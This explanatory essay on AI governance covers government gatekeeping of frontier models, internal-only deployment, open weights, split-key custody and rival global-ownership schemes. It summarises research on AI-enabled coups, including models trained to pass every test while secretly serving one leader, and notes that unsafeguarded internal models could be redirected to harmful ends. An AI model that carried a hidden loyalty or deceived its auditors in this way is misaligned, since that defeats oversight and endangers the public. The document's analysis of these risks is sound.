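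The government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said this made it hard to tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or hurt a company they disliked. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. There is no public proof of favouritism in either case, but secret criteria would hide any favouritism.

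Published criteria would help, but Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers could try to game the tests. Loesel would rather rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, but he wrote that in May, before the government delayed GPT-5.6 under a process that was also formally voluntary.

If the government gives up its veto, the decision returns to the company. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) proposes spending more on faster patching and stronger defences to reduce the need for a gatekeeper. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that less scrupulous companies may use it as a precedent.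 The administration, however, had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

### Coups that need few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are less concerned with markets than with someone using AI to seize a country. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and enough refusals can stop it. The paper identifies three ways in which AI more capable than people could remove that obstacle:

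- **Loyal replacements:** a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- **Secret loyalties:** the leader of an AI project could train models that pass every test but secretly serve that leader. These models might then run military equipment or build later models.
- **Exclusive access:** a few insiders could be the only people with superhuman help in hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design.

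Restricting access to a powerful model can concentrate power in the few people who still have it. Suppose only five executives can use the strongest model without safeguards. They could ask it to find weaknesses in government networks, plan how to divide their opponents and improve its own successor. Because the model does the work, they wouldn't need engineers or analysts, who might refuse to help or warn others. The restriction may keep criminals from using these abilities, but it doesn't stop the executives.

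Governments have kept comparable secrets even from their own leaders. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the atomic bomb project until President Roosevelt died.

The argument depends on abilities that AI may not have yet, and nobody has attempted such a coup. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share strong models with several independent groups, enforce rules on use and audit models for secret loyalties. They do not conclude that developers should publish their models' weights.

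### The developer's own use

Some developers already have models that only their staff can use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one it called Model 2, which was noticeably better than earlier models on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind.

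In November, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under consideration that would give outsiders limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

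An internal-only model would prevent outside misuse, unless someone stole it, but it would give the developer the largest possible advantage over everyone else. Competitors can't distill a model if they never see its answers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. At that rate, staff could do a year's ordinary work in three months of exclusive use. Research might not speed up as much, since it also depends on computing power.

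Staff also tend to work with fewer safeguards than customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which try to comply with any request. An employee with the right permissions could change such a system's instructions and direct it towards a harmful goal. The paper compares four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026:

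| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use | Systems only for scientific research are exempt, and developers judge which changes require a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Key terms have no definition, and the state gets summaries without the underlying test data |
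| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Much the same, although developers must register |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Only after outside release, as far as enforcement goes | Regulators can demand weights and code, but must already know where to look |

Neither state law includes independent verification of what the company reports. An executive who misused an internal model could therefore also influence the summary that the state receives. A company's internal bodies, such as OpenAI's safety committee, can object, but they too depend on somebody telling them about the misuse.

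Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use each internal model, how senior they are, which uses the company prohibits and whether it logs them. Regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details in private. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) goes further and recommends limits on internal access and use, which other safety-critical industries already have. For example, a company could require a second department to agree before anyone runs a version without safeguards. An outside body could keep the log so that executives could not delete the record of their own requests.

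### What open release would spread

Publishing the weights would end exclusive access, but it would also give dangerous abilities to everyone at once, and the developer could not take them back.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that the alarm about an open model as strong as Mythos lumps together too many unknowns, and that a broad policy against open models could leave cyber defenders less prepared. The point about defenders is plausible for software, where they can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but it doesn't apply to abilities that help attackers much more than defenders, as some in biology may.

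Publishing a model's weights also doesn't divide power equally, because running the model takes chips. Suppose a government has 100,000 suitable chips and a newspaper has ten. If both download the same model, the government can run 10,000 times as many copies, enough to read a whole country's messages while the newspaper checks a few documents. The newspaper is still much better off than it would be with no model, but publication would do less than defenders of open release suggest to weaken a government or company that already has most of the computing power.

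Sharing a model with selected rivals, courts, legislators and auditors falls between these extremes. It would reduce the insiders' advantage without making the model available to everyone, and the developer could still withdraw access. But somebody has to choose the recipients, and a gatekeeper who chose only friends would defeat the purpose.

### When keyholders are independent

Shared keys and logged use could stop insiders from running a model on their own, but only if the keyholders can say no to the same people. Take five keyholders, any three of whom can unlock the weights. These are invented:

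| Keyholder | Country | Who pays it | Where its key server runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | US | Customers | Cloud host A |
| Auditing firm | US | The developer | Cloud host A |
| University laboratory | US | The US government | Cloud host B |
| Government AI institute | UK | The UK government | Cloud host A |
| Research foundation | Japan | Private donors | Cloud host B |

One way to test the arrangement is to count how many shares each outside power could obtain or disable. The US government has authority over three of the five keyholders. If it could compel them to cooperate, it could unlock the model without the other two, and it could block a run by forbidding them to take part.

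The developer has its own share and some influence over the firm it pays. That gives it two at most, one too few.

Host A operates three of the key servers, so it can prevent any model run by switching them off. If it could also copy the shares from those servers, it could unlock the weights itself. Special hardware can protect the shares from copying, but it can't keep a server running after the host cuts the power.

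Replacing one keyholder solves most of these problems. Suppose a Brazilian auditor replaces the American one, gets its money from a fund that the developer does not control, and keeps its server on its own premises. No government, employer or host then has more than two shares. But if both hosts are American companies, the US government could still order them to shut down the other four servers. The June order affected users around the world through one American company in much the same way.

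Keyholders in different countries may still give in to the same pressure. In the nine-country project that Forethought proposes, the US would need five of the other eight founders to unlock a model, and some of those countries rely on American military protection. Forethought suggests that the other founders form a coalition before negotiating with the US, which would make them a stronger check on it.

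Independence is even harder to create within one government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under direct US control. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over major steps, such as training a new model. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a separate division would prepare to counter an internal power grab. These measures would make secret misuse harder. But if the president could dismiss the board members at will, they would be little more independent than employees.

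Keyholders also need their own sources of information. If all five rely on the developer's risk report, one error in it can mislead them all. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Even fully independent keyholders can't stop a developer from running the model if it has kept a readable copy of the weights. Keyholders also control only when the model runs, so if the developer had trained a secret loyalty into it, honest keyholders could approve a model that worked for one executive. Audits would have to find the loyalty first, and current methods can't reliably do that.

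### A shared project or a company open to investors

While Forethought's project relies on governments to check one another, Bostrom's open global investment model relies on shareholders and property law. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government, probably the US, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom thinks that rivals with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race or resort to sabotage, and that powerful investors would resist any attempt to seize the companies.

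| | Forethought's project | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run the strongest model | The project, once six of nine founders unlock it | The company, and the customers it chooses |
| Who can block it | Any four founders | The company's management and the host government |
| Who gets the profits | Investors, and countries that respect the limits on training | Shareholders |
| Protection against seizure | A divided key and shared kill switches | Property law and influential investors |

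Bostrom argues that a purely American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares it with his own proposal using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has equal shares and 1 if one person has everything. He puts the American project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so both are extremely unequal. The comparison is also about profits and influence, and shareholders have no right to run the AI model.

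Even the votes can stay with a few people. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each and class C shares, which could go to founders, carry 1,000, so 1,001 class C shares outvote a million class A shares. Bostrom calls the numbers illustrative and would like voting rights to be widely distributed too. But he notes that small groups hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, even though both companies are publicly traded. Large fund managers can also vote on behalf of many small investors, and three of them control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

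The host government would keep considerable power in Bostrom's model. It could stop sales abroad, or even to its own citizens, while insisting on full access for itself. Bostrom also expects that if AI advances quickly, much will depend on the judgement of the few people in key positions, which is the situation that worries Davidson and colleagues.

Forethought's plan puts tighter limits on those people if the divided key works. However, its nine founding countries have only about 9% of the world's population, and Forethought itself calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world. Other countries could get cheap but restricted API access if they stopped training frontier models. Bostrom's model could reach more customers and would be easier to start, because such companies already exist.

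The two plans could also be combined. A company with shareholders around the world could divide its key among independent holders, which would protect against a coup better than shares alone. Bostrom mentions a similar mechanism for remotely disabling chips if enough parties agree.

### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up, and whether attacks increase when they do. If the US government published who got early access and how long each review took, outsiders could look for favouritism. Engineers can test whether an operator can break into hardware that enforces a shared key. It is much harder to estimate how far a few people could get with exclusive access, since nobody can safely run the experiment.

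People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about which risks to accept. As an invented example, suppose publishing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.2 percentage points, and lower the yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship by 0.1 points. Publication would cause an average of 2,000 more deaths a year, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the protection against dictatorship was worth those deaths.

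They could also disagree about who has the right to decide. Some people would accept worse decisions from an elected government than from a company, because voters can remove the government. People outside the US can't vote in its elections, so they may see little difference between the two. Truthout asks whether the public may refuse the technology altogether, a choice that neither Forethought's project nor Bostrom's company would offer.
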